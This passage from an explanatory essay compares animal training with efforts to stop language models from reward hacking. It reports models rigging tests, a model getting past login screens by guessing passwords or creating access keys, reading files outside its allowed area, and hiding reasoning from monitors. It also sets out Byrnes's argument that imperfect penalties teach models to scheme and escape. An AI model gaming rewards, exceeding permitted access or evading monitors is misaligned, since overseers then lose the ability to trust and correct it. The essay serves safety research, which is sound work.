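Another suggestion is to mark the faulty step, as a clicker marks the right one. A person would point to where the model's reasoning went wrong instead of giving the whole answer a thumbs-down. This could help with the fruitless searches for leaked answers. A single reward for the whole attempt applies equally to the search and the honest work, whereas even a small penalty for the search alone would push the model away from searching. But someone has to find the faulty step, and scoring every step gives the model more chances to fool the grader. The benefit may also be modest, since the click in the trials with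 puppies and Labradors helped mainly when the exact form of the act mattered.

Rats also get stuck after a mistake, since they know that they chose wrongly but not what to do instead. The neuroscientist shows the rat which door hid the food and immediately runs the same trial again. Developers can show a model the right answer more directly, by training it on a written example. Repeating the same problem is riskier, and a new problem of the same kind would make a better second try. In the coding test with a wrong answer built in, the feedback after each failure gave the model the output it needed to rig its program. A rat could also pass the repeated trial by returning to the door where it last saw food.

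Sometimes the right response is to report that the task is impossible. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could give up on a coding problem or skip an item they couldn't complete. When the article was missing, the exploit rate fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The option helped less in the coding tests. Across all three situations, it greatly reduced exploits by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but the other models used exploits as often as before or slightly more. The models were already trained when they received these instructions, so the results don't show whether training a model to admit failure would work better.

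Varying the context, as animal trainers do when they practice in many places, has the best evidence. MacDiarmid's model had learned to behave well in chats but misbehaved elsewhere, and more varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked. But a model also generalizes from bad behavior it has learned, so adding training environments with loopholes could make its behavior worse.

### Reading transcripts and adding graders

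Anthropic found such a lesson in its own training because people read the transcripts. Some tasks for Mythos 5.1 opened on a login screen, but nobody had given the model a password. Training favored attempts that got past the screen by guessing a common password or, in more extreme cases, creating a new access key. The developers then tested the model on login screens in environments that had not shown this fault. It tried to get in by guessing every time, as did all the other Claude models tested, and in about 20% of attempts it did something more serious.

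An audit found that around half of the environments for this kind of work either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic removed the flawed ones from future training runs until it could improve them. It had tested the environments for loopholes before using them, but with older models that couldn't find some of the hacks. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

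As with S19's flying kicks, the score didn't show what was going on, and someone had to look to find out. Looking may become less effective, though, because Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its written reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor. An outside partner also found the model reading files outside the area set aside for it, which Anthropic's own tests had not detected.

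An extra grader is a little like a blind test, because it checks the work without relying on the first grader's judgment. It helps mostly with the kinds of hacks it was trained to recognize. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* trained a separate model, the auditor, to recognize hacks. The auditor's accuracy score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on padding (lengthening answers to get a better grade), or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. When one of the two domains was coding, the scores were only 0.55 to 0.62. Using an auditor trained on sycophancy still lowered the rate of gaming on coding tasks from 61.3% to 48.2%.

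Graders can also share the model's biases. Anthropic uses one Claude model to screen the training of another, and Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

A model can also pay attention to how it is graded, as Clever Hans paid attention to the people who judged his answers. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, most of its long coding episodes contained reasoning about a grader that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Anthropic doesn't think most of these episodes led to exploits, and a programmer who wonders what the tests will check isn't cheating. But a model that works out what its grader can check could use that knowledge to satisfy the grader without doing the task properly.

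### Punishing hacks that the grader catches

Developers can also subtract reward for a hack. Suppose a problem has no honest solution, so honest work earns 0. A hack earns 1 if the grader misses it and loses P if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a fraction d of all hacks, then

average reward for hacking = (1 − d) − dP = 1 − d(1 + P)

With a penalty of 4, hacking loses reward on average once the grader catches more than one hack in five, but a grader that meets this threshold can still reinforce some hacks. If it catches every crude hack and misses every subtle one, the subtle hacks earn 1 each time, however large the penalty is, so training removes the crude hacks and strengthens the subtle ones.

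In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes (2025) extends this problem to all reward functions that depend only on outward behavior and the state of the world, which he calls behaviorist. The definition covers a trainer's fish and biscuits and nearly all the reward functions in machine learning. He points out that a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying. Since no grader catches everything, training rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" more consistently than "follow the rules", and he expects models to learn the former.

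Dogs, which steal more when nobody is paying attention, give this part of the argument some support.

Byrnes also thinks a sufficiently capable AI would come to want to break rules on a large scale if it could do so safely, for example by secretly copying itself onto the internet and gathering money and power. Until it could, it would seem cooperative. He mainly means future systems that learn and plan somewhat as a brain does. He thinks today's language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, though he considers the danger less far-fetched for models trained heavily with automatic checks.

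A developer might set traps, called honeypots, in which the AI appears able to misbehave safely, and punish it when it does. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner learns which escapes fail but still wants to get out, and will leave if the guards are gone and the gate is open.

Readers of the post raised several objections:

- Training rewards a model for what it does over a limited time, so seeking power should pay only if it brings results within that time, which is currently short. Byrnes answered that people make plans far longer than any reward they have experienced. His ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan.
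- AI assistants that help with grading don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the AI in training can't systematically exploit them. Developers could start with trustworthy people and use each trusted assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to what he had written and revised the post, although he rejects the plan for other reasons.
- A reward based on an AI's internal states, which Byrnes prefers, could teach it to fake those states. He partly agreed, and noted that a reward for curiosity is not behaviorist but makes the problem worse.

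Whether the first objection holds depends on how developers train their models. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) deliberately keeps the time between an action and its reward short. It rewards each step based on an overseer's approval rather than the step's later results. COACH similarly gives an agent no reason to set up praise to collect later. Byrnes doubts that MONA can produce very capable systems.

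His argument is strongest on what imperfect punishment teaches. His weakest claim is that the lesson spreads from small violations to enormous ones, which he infers mostly by analogy with people. The reward alone also doesn't determine what a model learns from a hack. In MacDiarmid's study, models could earn the same reward for the same hacks and turn out quite differently, depending on what the developers had told them about hacking.

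### Telling the model that a hack is allowed

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a line to the model's instructions, during training only, that presents the unwanted behavior as acceptable. One line Jose and Stastny used was "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to hack, but in other situations it behaved about as well as models that had never hacked.

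According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the prompt works by tying the behavior to circumstances that don't arise in normal use, so flaws in the reward no longer shape how the model behaves after release. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows this in two small models, which hacked the reward nearly 100% of the time with an added sentence in the training instructions and almost never without it.

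The added sentence may work like a lamp that signals to a rat when pressing a lever will be rewarded. But the prompt also seems to change what hacking implies about the rest of the model's behavior, by presenting the hacking as innocent, and animal trainers have no obvious way to do that.

The timing of this message matters. Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. This appeared to work, as the model spoke well of hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. After it learned to hack, however, it was more misaligned than hacking models trained without the documents. Its runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

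When Jose and Stastny used documents to link hacking with judging acts by their consequences, models that learned to hack gave more answers of that kind. The researchers conclude that the documents could add a link but not break the existing one between hacking and bad behavior. They tested only one model and one environment, so a larger or better-designed set of documents might do more. Still, their result is a good reason not to judge training by what a model says about itself.

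Inoculation prompting isn't fully reliable. Golechha and colleagues found the most misalignment, on average, with a prompt that asked the model to hack, though they acknowledge that low rates and wide error bars make the result hard to interpret. Redwood Research notes that inoculated models in MacDiarmid's study remained somewhat misaligned and still hacked. One reason it suggests is that if the inoculation line always encourages hacking and hacking is always rewarded, the model does just as well by ignoring the line and hacking everywhere. Oliver Habryka's more basic objection, in *Reward Mismatches*, is that nobody can tell a model that hacking is fine on a task that really matters.

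Redwood Research proposes adding a desire that, like hunger, can be satisfied. Developers would give the model a simple desire to score well on the current task, so that any reward hacking during training would reinforce that desire rather than a worse one. After release, they would tell the model that it will get the highest score whatever it does. This would satisfy the desire and leave the model's other motives to determine its behavior.

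The proposal has a drawback familiar to trainers of well-fed animals. A sated pig may stop rooting its coins but also stop taking them to the bank. Redwood Research acknowledges that a satisfied model might be less driven to work hard. The proposal also relies on shaping the model's motives before reinforcement learning, possibly with invented documents, and Jose and Stastny's similar attempt backfired. However, they were trying to break an old association, and giving the model a new desire might count as adding one.

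### Instinct, instructions and copies

The best argument for comparing models with animals is that neither starts training as a blank slate. A pig comes to the task with ways of getting food, and a pretrained model comes with patterns from human writing. Jose and Stastny think that models learn to link reward hacking with other bad behavior during pretraining. If so, rewarding a hack also brings out related behavior, much as Timberlake expected rewarding one small feeding act to bring out others. The Brelands' warning that a trainer has to know what the animal brings to the task would then apply to models too.

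The comparison does not hold for reward, since the pigs lost food by rooting, while a model hacks because hacking is rewarded. The unrewarded misbehavior that accompanies hacking looks more like instinct, but it depends on the hacking, and closing the loopholes prevented both. With longer training, the pigs drifted toward instinct, but models may move the opposite way, since Byrnes expects heavy reinforcement learning to dilute the good influence of pretraining.

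Developers can also tell a model not to use an exploit, whereas no one could have told the Brelands' raccoon to stop rubbing its coins. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models this kind of instruction, use of the exploit fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely hacked anyway. Exploits nearly disappeared in a task where a model could log invalid sales to meet a quota, but the instruction did much less in the coding tests. A model that understands the instruction may still not comply, and a developer has to know about an exploit before forbidding it.

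Developers can also copy a model and start again, which the Brelands couldn't do with their raccoon. Jose and Stastny trained copies of the same model with and without the inoculating line, and repeated each version several times. Such comparisons make causes much easier to identify in models than in animals, at least for researchers who can afford the computing. Copying also spreads mistakes. Anthropic removed the faulty login tasks from its later training runs, but Mythos 5.1 had already learned from them, and every copy of it has the same weights.
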